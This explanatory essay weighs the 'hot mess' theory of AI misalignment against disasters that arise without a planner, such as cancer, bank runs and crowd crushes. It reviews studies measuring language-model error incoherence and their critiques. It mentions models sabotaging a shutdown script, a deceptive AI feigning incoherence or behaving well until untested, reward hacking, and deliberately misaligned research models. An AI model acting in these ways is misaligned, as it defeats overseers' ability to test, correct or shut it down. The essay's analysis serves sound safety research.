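# Disasters without a planner, and what they show about incoherent AI

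## The question and its terms

Disasters without a planner are large harms that arise from many separate actions or events, none of them directed at causing the harm. Examples include cancers, invasive species, market crashes, bank runs, crowd crushes and riots. They bear on a dispute about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system that misbehaves without pursuing any consistent goal could harm a whole society, or could only cause accident-scale harm.

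The dispute goes back to 2023, when Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher then at Google Brain, published his hot mess theory of AI misalignment. A misaligned AI is a system that behaves in ways its developers or users don't intend, and he described two ways this could happen. The system might be "supercoherent", pursuing a wrong goal more consistently than any person or institution pursues anything. He thought this would pose an existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or to its control over its own future. Or the system might act in ways that serve no consistent goal, and the dangers would then resemble "industrial accidents or misinformation" (quoted in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a point-by-point reply on the forum LessWrong). He thought this second outcome was more likely.

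He and his co-authors repeated the prediction in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026), after measuring how consistently language models err. They expect that AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents, and will less often pursue a wrong goal consistently. To illustrate, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

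### From a wrong goal to a catastrophe

The argument that Sohl-Dickstein was answering has four steps:

1. People build AI systems more capable than themselves.
2. Such a system pursues one goal consistently, and the goal differs from what its makers intended.
3. The system resists correction and gathers resources, because both help with almost any goal.
4. Being so capable, it succeeds, and people lose control of their future for good.

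Resistance to correction is on this list even though no designer would ask for it. The reason is the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that even AI systems with harmless goals would develop such tendencies unless their designers counteracted them. In the transcript of the accompanying talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't win games while it is switched off, so if chess is its only goal, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It also has reasons to copy itself onto other machines and to take resources.

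*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the thesis its usual form. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because these would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal for a wide range of goals and situations. Bostrom's list includes self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. On this account, a modest goal is no safeguard. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep spending resources on recounting them, as long as it had no better use for those resources.

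*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) deals with objectives that reward an outcome, such as a cure for cancer, without specifying the method. A more capable system can use more extreme methods and so could do more harm. The paper proposes limiting capability to reduce this risk.

Not everyone accepts the thesis in the strong form the argument requires. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three easily confused claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He observes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would still not rob a bank, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. He finds that the leading arguments do not establish the claim about permanent disempowerment.

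Sohl-Dickstein objects to an earlier step in the argument. Thorstad's bank customer weighs several goals against each other, whereas a hot mess has no stable goal for power to serve. It also lacks a reason to resist correction, since a system that pursues one goal on Monday and another on Tuesday gains little from guarding Monday's. Sohl-Dickstein added that developers would be warned by incoherent behaviour at every stage, while a supercoherent AI could cooperate until its goal diverged from human interests. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* questions this, partly because a clever supercoherent system could pretend to be less coherent than it is.

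It is unclear how much coherence a system needs to seek power. The same reply offers the United States Congress as a counter-example, one of the least coherent organisations in Sohl-Dickstein's informal survey. If Congress had the power to achieve almost anything, it would presumably still secure its position and resources. By contrast, Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes "pseudo-agents", machines that push towards an outcome without taking every opportunity to bring it about. Her scale runs from a thermostat to a system that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Somewhere near the thermostat's end, she imagines a machine made of a huge number of fixed reflexes. It tidies a house reliably, but it never looks for new ways to do so and has nothing in it that would make it more coherent. Both examples seem sound. A system can probably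 seek power without being maximally coherent, and it can be useful with less coherence than power-seeking requires.

If Sohl-Dickstein is right that incoherent systems do not seek power, one route to catastrophe is closed. The further claim that any remaining harm will be no larger than an industrial accident assumes that harm to a whole society needs something steering towards it, which the argument about goals does not show. Sohl-Dickstein himself seems not to have held this assumption firmly. According to the LessWrong reply, he later remarked on Twitter that losing control of a whole collection of hot messes was a worryingly plausible scenario.

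### Agents, planners and coherence

An agent is anything that chooses actions, whether a person, a firm or an AI program working with tools. A planner is a single mind or organisation that foresees an outcome and works towards it, as a couple does with their wedding. Every driver in a traffic jam is an agent, and most of them planned their journeys, but the jam has no planner.

A system can cause harm that nobody planned without malfunctioning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls a catastrophe "accidental" if nobody intended it, even if the system that caused it was carrying out its assigned task well.

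Coherence is how well a system's behaviour fits the pursuit of one stable set of goals across situations. Someone who saves for a house all week and gambles the savings away on Saturday has little of it, even if each day makes sense taken alone. Economists have a sharper example, the circular preference. Omohundro describes a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller drives in circles, uses up fuel and never arrives anywhere better by his own standards. No scoring of the three cities can represent his preferences, because it would have to satisfy

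u(Memphis) > u(New York) > u(Chicago) > u(Memphis),

and no number is greater than itself. An agent is fully coherent in the economists' sense if it acts as though it had such a scoring, a utility function, and always chose the action with the highest expected score.

Omohundro expected advanced AI systems to remove their own inconsistencies, since rivals can exploit them. Bostrom was less sure they would, because an agent that does not expect to meet a cunning bookmaker loses little by holding some incoherent beliefs. Self-repair can also fail. Grace imagines a creature with circular preferences among fruits that notices it values oranges inconsistently, adjusts their value to match that of pears, and ends up just as incoherent as before. So incoherence is not guaranteed to disappear as systems improve, although there is some pressure toward coherence.

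Error incoherence is a narrower notion. It is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts rather than from a constant mistake. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a rock is extremely coherent by this measure.

Experts disagree about whether AI systems have goals of their own. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, one participant attributed harm to human values in the model and denied that the AI had goals. Another counted any harmful action that humans didn't intend as "pursuing a goal". Misaligned AI can be defined by its behaviour without settling this disagreement.

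### Selection, feedback and catastrophe

Selection happens when variants that spread or persist better than others become more common, and it requires no foresight. For example, people are more likely to copy a chain letter if it threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain. After some rounds, most of the letters in circulation contain threats, whatever the first writers intended.

Positive feedback is a loop in which a change, whether good or bad, causes more of the same change. When a microphone is too near its loudspeaker, it picks up the amplified sound and sends it round again, and the sound builds into a howl. If each trip round the loop multiplies the signal by a factor g, then n trips multiply it by gⁿ. Fifty trips make the signal about 117 times as strong if g is 1.1, but reduce it to about half a per cent of its original strength if g is 0.9. The howl occurs only if g is above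 1, and moving the microphone a little may be enough to move g from one side of 1 to the other. In a real room, the growth stops when the amplifier reaches its limit.

A catastrophe is very large, hard-to-reverse harm to a whole society or to humanity. A failure of the food supply from which a country cannot recover for generations is a catastrophe, while an explosion that levels a factory and kills hundreds of people is a disaster. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, so there will be borderline cases, but a single bank run or crowd crush clearly falls short.

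### How harm arises without a planner

Selection among copies causes some of these disasters. Things reproduce with variation, the variants that spread best take over, and their spreading does the damage. Abilities can also accumulate, because each round of selection starts from the variants that spread best in the last. Cancer is selection of this kind among the cells of one body. Invasive species carry abilities that evolved in one place into ecosystems with few defences against them.

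In other cases each choice is sensible on its own. At a concert the front row stands to see better, the row behind must stand to see at all, and soon everyone is standing with no better view than before. Bank runs have the same structure, since each depositor has good reason to withdraw if the others are withdrawing. Riots can grow in a similar way, as people join who would have stayed out of a smaller one.

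Harm can also come from physical or rule-driven feedback, with hardly anyone making choices at the decisive moment. Falling dominoes are a simple model of this. In a crowd crush, force passes through bodies packed too tightly to move away from it. In some market crashes, automated trading programs respond to falling prices by selling, which lowers prices further.

Real events mix these causes. The people in a crowd decided to come, and traders had reasons for writing the selling rules. The division is still useful because the remedies differ. Reassuring depositors may stop a bank run, but reassuring a crowd does not reduce the pressure in a packed corridor.

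### Incoherent parts and an uncoordinated whole

Whether a system as a whole has an aim is a separate question from whether its parts have consistent aims. Each person in the concert audience knows exactly what they want, but the audience as a whole has no aim. Conversely, a firm full of forgetful and inconsistent employees may keep to one purpose for decades because its procedures catch their mistakes.

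Omohundro remarked in passing that irrationality in a whole often comes from conflict between individually rational parts. The same can happen among AI systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists collusion, communication failures and conflict as risks that arise when systems interact, even when each is aligned.

Sohl-Dickstein's claim was about a single AI whose behaviour fits no one goal. A bank run is evidence about groups, since clear-headed depositors together bring about a result that none of them wants. Applying that evidence to incoherent AI also requires showing that a group can keep such a process going when its members are incoherent, and it is not obvious that it can. Depositors who acted at random would not all turn up at the bank on the same morning. But selection works on cancer cells even though they have no aims to be consistent about.

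### What a case can prove

One case is enough to refute the claim that something never happens, and a case used this way is called an existence proof. For example, if a toaster has once burned down a house, then toasters can burn down houses. To work out how often they do, we also need to know how many toasters there are and how many have never burned down a house.

A well-documented disaster without a planner likewise proves that great harm can happen without anyone steering towards it, but only at the scale of that disaster. A crush that kills hundreds shows that hundreds can die this way, but leaves open whether a whole society could. Nor does it show that such an outcome is likely for AI. To show that, one would need to know how often similar conditions ended safely, as when a dense crowd dispersed or a bank stayed open despite anxious depositors, and have grounds for thinking that the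 same causes operate among AI systems.

The argument about power-seeking AI has the same gap between possibility and likelihood. Thorstad discusses a version by Joe Carlsmith with six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. The premises are that by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; that there are strong incentives to do so; that aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive; that some of the misaligned ones seek power over people; that this scales to the disempowerment of all humanity; and that this outcome is an existential catastrophe. For illustration, if each premise had a probability of 0.8, the probability of the conclusion would be 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. At 0.5 each, it would be under 2 per cent. We cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth just by showing that every step could happen.

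An argument that incoherent AI could lead to catastrophe would need its own premises: many systems interact, some loop among them has a factor above 1, and nothing stops the loop before the damage becomes irreversible. Evidence from tumours, banks and crowds may support some of these premises and have no bearing on the others.

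## What has been measured about incoherence in AI models

### The 2023 survey

When Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory, there was no agreed way to measure coherence, so he asked people to judge it. He recruited 14 acquaintances, all with a PhD or working towards one, and most with research experience in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people (one of whom had also written a list) then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell them his hypothesis.

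The intelligence question asked how capable an entity is, regardless of how well it uses that capability. The coherence question had three parts: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models alike, the more intelligent one group ranked an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. The models were judged far less coherent than living creatures ranked as equally intelligent.

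The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. The trend was larger than the standard errors, but Sohl-Dickstein warned that people may have read the question in different ways. A company with dozens of product lines, for example, fits no single simple goal, but its divisions may not undermine each other, so one rater could call it incoherent and another coherent. People may also call behaviour incoherent because they don't understand it. He suggested that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but have reasons that are harder for us to follow. He called the survey a pilot, and rankings from eleven people who all knew him are only preliminary evidence.

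He also saw that a less coherent entity could still be more effective. On his rough account, effectiveness is total capability multiplied by the share applied coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while the coherent share falls from 90 to 30 per cent, effectiveness rises from 9 to 30. So even if the survey is right, more intelligent systems could do more harm despite being less coherent.

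### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, who presented their paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, replaced opinions with repeated trials. They gave a model the same task many times. Suppose the right answer is t, the model's answer on one attempt is Y, and the average of its answers is m. Then

average of (Y − t)² = (m − t)² + average of (Y − m)².

The left side is the mean squared error. The first term on the right is the squared bias, which is the error that remains after averaging all the attempts. The second is the variance, the spread of the attempts around their average. Error incoherence is the variance divided by the mean squared error, so it runs from 0 to 1.

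If a model always overestimates the length of a bridge by 3 metres, its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 0. If a second model is 3 metres too high half the time and 3 metres too low the other half, its average is right, so its bias is 0, but every estimate is 3 metres from that average, so its variance is 9. Both models have a mean squared error of 9, but the first has an error incoherence of 0 and the second has an error incoherence of 1. Because error incoherence is a ratio, it does not measure how large or how frequent the errors are.

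Multiple-choice answers have no distances between them, so the researchers compared probabilities instead. They treated each attempt as a distribution over the options and computed a central distribution from all the attempts. Bias is the divergence between the central distribution and the correct answer, and variance is the average divergence between the central distribution and each attempt. The central distribution is a geometric mean, which multiplies probabilities where an ordinary average adds them, and this choice has turned out to matter a good deal.

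### Longer reasoning, larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included hard science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs of real software faults, checked by unit tests (SWE-bench), and safety questions, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts per question.

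Their most robust finding is that error incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer. In the coding tasks, it rose with the number of actions. Because harder questions also take longer, the researchers then compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length of reasoning. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much more scattered. By contrast, telling a model to reason for longer slightly reduced error incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because models with more room to reason can catch more mistakes.

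The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less scattered on easy MMLU questions and more scattered on the hardest ones, although the researchers describe the second trend as noisy. Errors on the hardest questions also became more scattered with size in Google's Gemma 3 family, but not in Meta's Llama 3 family. In the revised version of their blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence "inconsistent" and conclude only that scale alone is unlikely to remove scattered errors.

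They also built an artificial test in which they knew exactly what the goal was. They wrote an optimiser, a program that moves downhill in small steps towards the lowest point of a surface, and trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to predict its next step. The surface was a four-dimensional bowl,

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

where b is the lowest point and the matrix A sets the shape. They chose A so that the bowl curved 50 times as strongly in its steepest direction as in its shallowest. The networks had between 47 thousand and 5 million parameters and learned from 20,000 recorded descents. Each then made its own descents of 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. Larger networks finished nearer the bottom, and their bias shrank much faster than their variance. The researchers infer that the networks learn the right target before they learn to reach it reliably.

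This experiment is only loosely related to the question about misaligned AI. The networks always output their most probable next token, so the variance here is between starting points, whereas in the other experiments it is between repeated attempts. Also, a small network that stops short of the bottom does so because it lacks skill, not because it prefers the place where it stopped, so its bias is a poor proxy for a wrong goal.

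Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate what causes scattered errors, and that their method requires a known right answer, which rules out most open-ended goals and any hidden ones. They also divide bias into two parts: the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the designers wanted. Greater capability should shrink the first gap and the variance, but not the second gap. The researchers worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, the second gap will come to dominate the error, and a very capable model's failures would then be consistent. They therefore recommend more work on reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the intended task.

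### Is it coherence?

Critics immediately objected to calling this measure coherence, and the authors largely accepted the point. One of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name, and they revised the wording of the blog post. They also listed what they had not studied, including whether the errors within a single run are consistent with one another.

That omission seems to me to matter more than the name for judging danger. An agent could pick a wrong goal at random at the start of each run and then pursue it steadily until the run ends. Its errors across many runs would scatter in every direction, giving it an error incoherence close to 1, even though it would behave within any one run like the single-minded system in the classic argument. Persistence within a run is a practical concern because groups of AI agents have already kept up joint misconduct for days.

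The measure may also combine several kinds of failure. A model may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, never look up a fact that would have stopped it, or have all the facts and weigh them badly. All three can produce errors that vary between attempts. Repeating the instruction just before the decision should fix the first but would not help with the third. Nobody seems to have run this test on the paper's data, so we don't know how common each kind is.

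In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) recomputed the measure with the original code and data and found a more damaging problem in the arithmetic. In the multiple-choice experiments behind the results on model size, each attempt is a single letter, so the geometric mean puts nearly all its weight on the most common letter. If that letter is correct, the bias vanishes and every remaining error counts as variance. A model that is right eight times out of nine therefore has an error incoherence of 1.0, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125.

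For a whole set of questions, as Graham and colleagues show, the measure is roughly

(attempts that differ from the model's most common answer) / (attempts that differ from the correct answer).

An invented example shows how this affects a comparison between models. Suppose a weak model answers the same ten questions repeatedly. It gives the same wrong answer every time to five of them, and gets the other five right 80 per cent of the time. On average, in each round of ten answers, it departs from its usual answer once and is wrong six times, so its error incoherence is 1/6, or about 0.17. A stronger model always gets the first five right and gets the others right 90 per cent of the time. It departs from its usual answer half as often, but all its errors are departures, so its error incoherence is 1. It is more accurate and more consistent than the weak model, but its error incoherence is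 six times as high.

In the coding measure, if a model's programs pass a given unit test in a fraction p of attempts, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p). The error incoherence for that test is the ratio of variance to error, which is p, so the model's failures appear more incoherent as its pass rate rises.

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures of inconsistency to the same answers, such as how often two attempts at a question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of the three families. The same happened on GPQA. Hägele and colleagues had claimed only a mixed relationship between incoherence and model size, but the increases with size now look like a product of the measure.

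The finding about length is harder to explain in this way. Accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, which by itself should tend to lower error incoherence, but error incoherence rose. A LessWrong post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, suggests instead that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one. If so, the scatter would come from the questions and would appear whichever model answered them. The comparison within each question does not rule this out. The explanation may not matter much to someone who only wants to predict errors on long tasks, but it matters for the theory that the models themselves are a hot mess.

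### A test for contradictions

Even a coherent model may give varied answers when a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference between the options. Graham and colleagues mention an experiment in which models sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down, apparently to preserve themselves. Most of this resistance disappeared when other researchers clearly stated in the instructions that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task. Similar ambiguity could explain the most striking transcript in the hot mess paper, in which Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

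Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear-cut answers, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times. A separate language model then grouped the replies by position, treating two positions as different only if no single agent could sincerely hold both. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5, averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers designed the test to flag only glaring contradictions and do not claim that it proves these models coherent.

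Models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned did much worse. One, trained on insecure code, averaged about 2.4 positions. Another had learned harmless facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. It often answered as Hitler when asked who it was, and it was just as likely to name Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" So current laboratory models of misalignment look like hot messes. But the narrow training may be the cause, since mixing ordinary examples into the data restored normal consistency in two models with politically slanted training. Two of the least consistent models had also lost 16 and 20 percentage points on a test of school mathematics. These results are not good evidence about misaligned systems that arise in other ways.

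### From scattered errors to policy

Hägele and colleagues suggest that safety work should pay relatively more attention to unpredictable accidents. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts their observations but argues that this conclusion doesn't follow. She describes a third kind of failure, "epistemic drift", in which a model stays consistent and passes its checks while its answers gradually move away from the truth. As evidence that one-off checks can miss problems, she cites a study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices cleared by the US regulator, in which 43 per cent of recalls came within a year of authorisation. Early recalls show that approval missed something, but not that the devices drifted. Kinne also founded a company with a method for detecting such drift, so she stands to benefit if others accept her diagnosis. Even so, her general point holds. A drifting model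 is biased, but testers will detect the bias only if their answer key is up to date.

A deceptive system raises a similar difficulty. The authors replied to critics that such a system would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. This is true if the tests include the occasion on which it acts. If it behaves well in every test and waits to act, the testers will record only its honest mistakes, which may well be scattered.

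There is also a theoretical argument for expecting incoherence. Hägele and colleagues point out that systems that reliably optimise one fixed goal are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible dynamical systems. Critics replied that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, which language models do. Hägele and colleagues agreed, and said their point was that instilling any such property takes work. Developers are putting a great deal of work into models' performance on long, difficult tasks, so the argument gives little reason to expect incoherence to last.

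### When scattered errors cancel

If an AI system's errors scatter, averaging its answers may partly cancel them. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, while the bias stayed the same.

Errors cancel this well only when they are independent. Suppose that N systems each make an error with mean zero and variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum has N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the mean:

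σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

With 1,000 systems and no correlation, the standard deviation of the mean is about 0.03σ, and almost all the variation cancels. With a correlation ρ of only 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.32σ, ten times as much. A thousand such systems average out no better than ten independent ones, and adding more hardly helps, because the standard deviation never falls below √ρ σ.

Averaging o4-mini's answers worked so well because repeated attempts at a fixed question are close to independent. But thousands of deployed copies of a model share their training, so if they all meet the same unfamiliar event, they may misjudge it in the same way. This is correlated failure, in which many units fail together because they share a cause. Switching to another supplier may not remove it, since earlier studies that Hägele and colleagues cite found that larger models tend to make more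 correlated errors, even across companies.

Cancelling also requires errors that can offset each other. If one purchasing system orders too much grain and another too little, the total may come out about right. An unusually good year at one power station does nothing to reverse a meltdown at another. When a single failure is irreversible, what counts is the chance that it happens at all. For N independent systems that each fail with probability p, this is

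1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

For 1,000 systems with a failure probability of one in a thousand, it is about 63 per cent, and every additional system raises it.

Isolated accidents are common when systems fail independently, whereas correlation makes accidents rarer but potentially much larger. If the same 1,000 systems always failed together, the chance of any failure would drop back to one in a thousand, but a failure would involve all of them. A country that could absorb one meltdown might not survive a thousand on the same day.

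Combining several answers before acting can still help. For instance, ten copies of a model could vote on a plan before one of them carries it out. Hägele and colleagues consider this impractical for long sequences of actions, because each step changes the world, which usually can't be reset for another attempt.

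## Cancer: how selection among cells builds harmful abilities

Averaging cancels random errors because it gives each one the same weight. Cells also make random errors when they copy their DNA before dividing, but some of these errors cause a cell to leave more descendants than its neighbours, so they become more common instead of averaging out. Over years or decades, they can turn one ordinary cell into a tumour that draws in its own blood supply, survives attack by the immune system and spreads to other organs, even though none of its cells has a goal and nothing planned it.

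### Clonal evolution

The standard account of this process is that of the pathologist Peter Nowell in *The Clonal Evolution of Tumor Cell Populations* (1976). It has four steps:

1. A change in one cell weakens the controls on its growth, so its line multiplies faster than the cells around it.
2. Its descendants, which together form a clone, spread through the tissue.
3. The clone keeps producing new variants, because tumour cells make more genetic errors per division than normal cells do. Nearly all of these variants die out, either because their metabolism works badly or because the immune system destroys them.
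4. Occasionally a variant outgrows the rest of the tumour. Its descendants take over, and the process returns to step 3.

The third step contains a positive feedback loop. A mutation that damages the machinery for copying or repairing DNA makes all later mutations more frequent, including those that damage the machinery further. Nowell noted that faulty cell divisions are fairly rare in early, benign growths and common in advanced cancers.

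Part of the evidence that most tumours begin with a single cell came from women's X chromosomes. A woman has two, but each of her cells uses only one, and her healthy tissues contain some cells that use one and some that use the other. In a tumour, typically every cell uses the same one, as expected if they all descend from one cell. Nowell mentions a few exceptions, mainly growths that viruses cause.

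Biologists long took Nowell's model to mean that each new clone replaces the last. *Cancer evolution* recounts how Gloria Heppner challenged this view by showing that one tumour can contain several genetically different populations at once. This matters for treatment because a drug is then used against many variants at the same time.

### How bodies hold cells in check

Cancer is less common than the number of cell divisions in a long life might suggest, because natural selection has also worked on whole animals, and animals whose cells multiplied freely left fewer offspring. Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, describe a body as a system of cooperation with five foundations. Cells limit their own division, die when they are damaged or no longer needed, do the specialised work of their tissue, share oxygen and nutrients, and maintain their common surroundings,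 such as the protein scaffold between them.

Aktipis and colleagues use "cheating" for any breach of these rules that helps a cell multiply at the body's expense. They add that they don't mean the cell has a strategy. For example, a cell may keep dividing because it has lost the gene that would have stopped it.

Bodies have several defences against such cells. Most cells in an adult can divide only a few times or not at all. Those that can divide must first pass several redundant checks, and if a cell starts to multiply when it shouldn't, internal mechanisms kill it or permanently stop it from dividing. A single mutation rarely causes cancer because the other checks still work.

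Comparisons between species suggest that these defences evolved in response to the danger. Whales and elephants have less cancer than their size would predict, a puzzle known as Peto's paradox. They have far more cells than smaller animals, and those cells divide for longer, so they should have far more cancer if every cell carried the same risk. Some small animals are even better protected. Researchers have dissected more than 380 naked mole-rats from laboratory colonies without finding a malignant tumour.

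### The size of the advantage

Suppose that a variant leaves 10 per cent more descendants per generation than the cells around it, and that it starts as one cell in a million. Its odds, meaning the number of variant cells for each ordinary cell, grow by a factor of 1.1 in every generation. It makes up half the population when the odds reach 1, so for an advantage s the number of generations n satisfies

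10⁻⁶ × (1 + s)ⁿ = 1, or n = ln(10⁶) / ln(1 + s).

With s = 0.1, this gives about 145 generations, or 19 months if the cells divide every four days. The variant stays rare for most of that time. Halfway through, it makes up only about one cell in a thousand.

Real advantages may be much smaller. Bozic, Antal and colleagues (2010), in *Accumulation of driver and passenger mutations during tumor progression*, estimate the average advantage at 0.4 per cent. They distinguish driver mutations, which help a cell multiply, from passenger mutations, which make no difference but are present because they occurred in a cell that also had a driver. A typical solid tumour has 40 to 100 mutations that alter its genes, of which 5 to 15 are drivers.

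Nobody can watch a driver spread through a patient for decades, so Bozic and colleagues estimated the drivers' advantage from passengers, which accumulate at a steady rate with each cell division. The number of passengers in a tumour by its third or fourth driver indicates how long the drivers took to arise and spread, and so how large their advantage was. They estimated an advantage of 0.40 per cent from 14 brain tumours and 0.41 per cent from nine pancreatic tumours. With an advantage of 0.4 per cent, a driver takes about 3,460 generations to spread from one cell in a million to half the population, or 28 years if the cells divide every three days.

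This sum assumes that the population stays the same size, whereas a tumour grows. Bozic and colleagues therefore calculated how long a growing clone with k drivers takes, on average, to produce a lasting clone with k + 1:

τₖ = (T / ks) × ln(2ks / u).

Here T is the time between divisions and u is the chance that a division adds a driver, estimated at 3.4 in 100,000. With three days between divisions, the second driver takes about 11 years, the third another 6 and the fourth another 4 or 5. The waits get shorter because each driver makes the clone grow faster, so it soon has more cells in which the next mutation can occur.

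Even a helpful mutation usually disappears. A cell with k drivers has a probability of only about 2ks of founding a lasting line, which is 0.8 per cent for the first driver. Most such cells die or stop dividing before they have enough descendants to make the line unlikely to die out by chance. Chance also makes a great difference to the patient. Bozic and colleagues simulated six tumours with identical settings. After 20 years, one was still microscopic and had only just gained its second driver. Another gained its second driver in under 5 years and would have weighed hundreds of grams by year 25.

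The model predicted that patients with an inherited condition that fills the colon with polyps would be 25 years old on average and have 35 polyps when they entered one clinical study. The actual figures were 24 years and 41 polyps. The model did worse on a second study, predicting an average of 1.5 polyps where doctors counted 6.7.

Other estimates differ widely. The model in *Genetic progression and the waiting time to cancer* (Beerenwinkel, Antal and colleagues, 2007) needed an advantage of about 1 per cent per mutation. *A tug-of-war between driver and passenger mutations in cancer* (2014) arrives at about 40 per cent, a hundred times the 0.4 per cent of Bozic and colleagues. Much of the gap comes from how the models treat passengers. In the tug-of-war model they are slightly harmful, so drivers must be strong enough to outweigh them. None of these figures is a direct measurement, and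 0.4 per cent is best read as what the data imply if passengers are harmless. If it is roughly right, an advantage far too small to notice in a laboratory dish over a few weeks is enough to produce a fatal disease within a lifetime.

Selection among cells also has a weakness. Tumour cells do not mix their genes as sexually reproducing animals do, so a helpful mutation stays linked to the harmful ones in the same cell. Tilk and colleagues (2019) found that in all the cancers they examined, selection was weaker in tumours with more mutations. They used simulations to test whether this linkage could explain the pattern.

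### The hallmarks of cancer

In 2000 the biologists Douglas Hanahan and Robert Weinberg proposed that most human cancers acquire the same six abilities, which they called hallmarks. They added two more in *Hallmarks of cancer* (2011). In 2022 Hanahan proposed four further candidates, and some reviews now count 14 hallmarks. According to Cell Press's *A framework for understanding (and researching) what causes human cancers*, his latest revision, *Hallmarks of cancer* (2026), has nine hallmarks and separately lists five conditions that make them easier to acquire, such as unstable DNA and inflammation. The list is only one way of organising the evidence, but the original six have stayed on it throughout.

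The Jackson Laboratory's *The Hallmarks of Cancer* (2026) explains the nine, two of which concern growth. Normal cells divide when they receive a signal, which proteins such as RAS pass on by switching between an active and an inactive state. Certain mutations in RAS keep the signal going, so the cell divides without receiving a new one. Tumours also lose the proteins that hold division back. The best known is p53, which stops a cell with damaged DNA from dividing until it has repaired the damage, or makes it destroy itself. More than half of human cancers involve a fault in the gene for p53.

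Two more abilities remove limits on a cell's life. Tumour cells resist the self-destruct programmes that would otherwise remove them, and they escape a limit on the number of times a cell can divide. The ends of a cell's chromosomes shorten at each division, and the cell stops dividing when they become too short. Cancer cells make an enzyme, telomerase, that rebuilds the ends.

The next three help a tumour feed itself and spread. A tumour needs oxygen and nutrients, so it must lie close to blood vessels. Cancer cells release growth factors such as VEGF that cause nearby vessels to sprout new branches. They also use a wider range of fuels than most healthy cells do, including lactate from their surroundings. Finally, they invade neighbouring tissue and travel through the blood and lymph to start new tumours elsewhere. This spread, called metastasis, is a main cause of cancer deaths.

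The eighth hallmark is evading destruction by the immune system. Immune cells normally become less active after a period of fighting, which protects the body from lasting inflammation. Tumours trigger this decline early and also keep immune cells away. The ninth is plasticity, the ability of a tumour cell to return to an immature state or take on traits of another cell type.

A list of abilities does not explain how tumours acquire them, as Hanahan notes in the 2022 review *Hallmarks of Cancer*. The enabling conditions were added for this reason. In their textbook chapter, Hanahan and Weinberg (2014) observe that the order in which tumours acquire the hallmarks, and the importance of each, seem to vary from cancer to cancer.

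### Why unrelated tumours become alike

A tumour in one person's lung and a tumour in another person's bowel become alike without any contact, because they face the same obstacles. A clone stays at a few cells unless it ignores signals to stop growing. Once it ignores them, it soon outgrows its oxygen supply, and only a variant that attracts blood vessels can grow further. The immune system and the walls between tissues are later obstacles. These obstacles differ little from one body to another, so the variants that get past them tend to have the same abilities.

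Some of the resemblance comes from the definition of malignancy, since doctors call a growth malignant only if it invades or spreads. Doctors are also less likely to see growths that stall at an earlier obstacle. But neither point explains why so many cancers rebuild their chromosome ends or have a faulty p53 gene.

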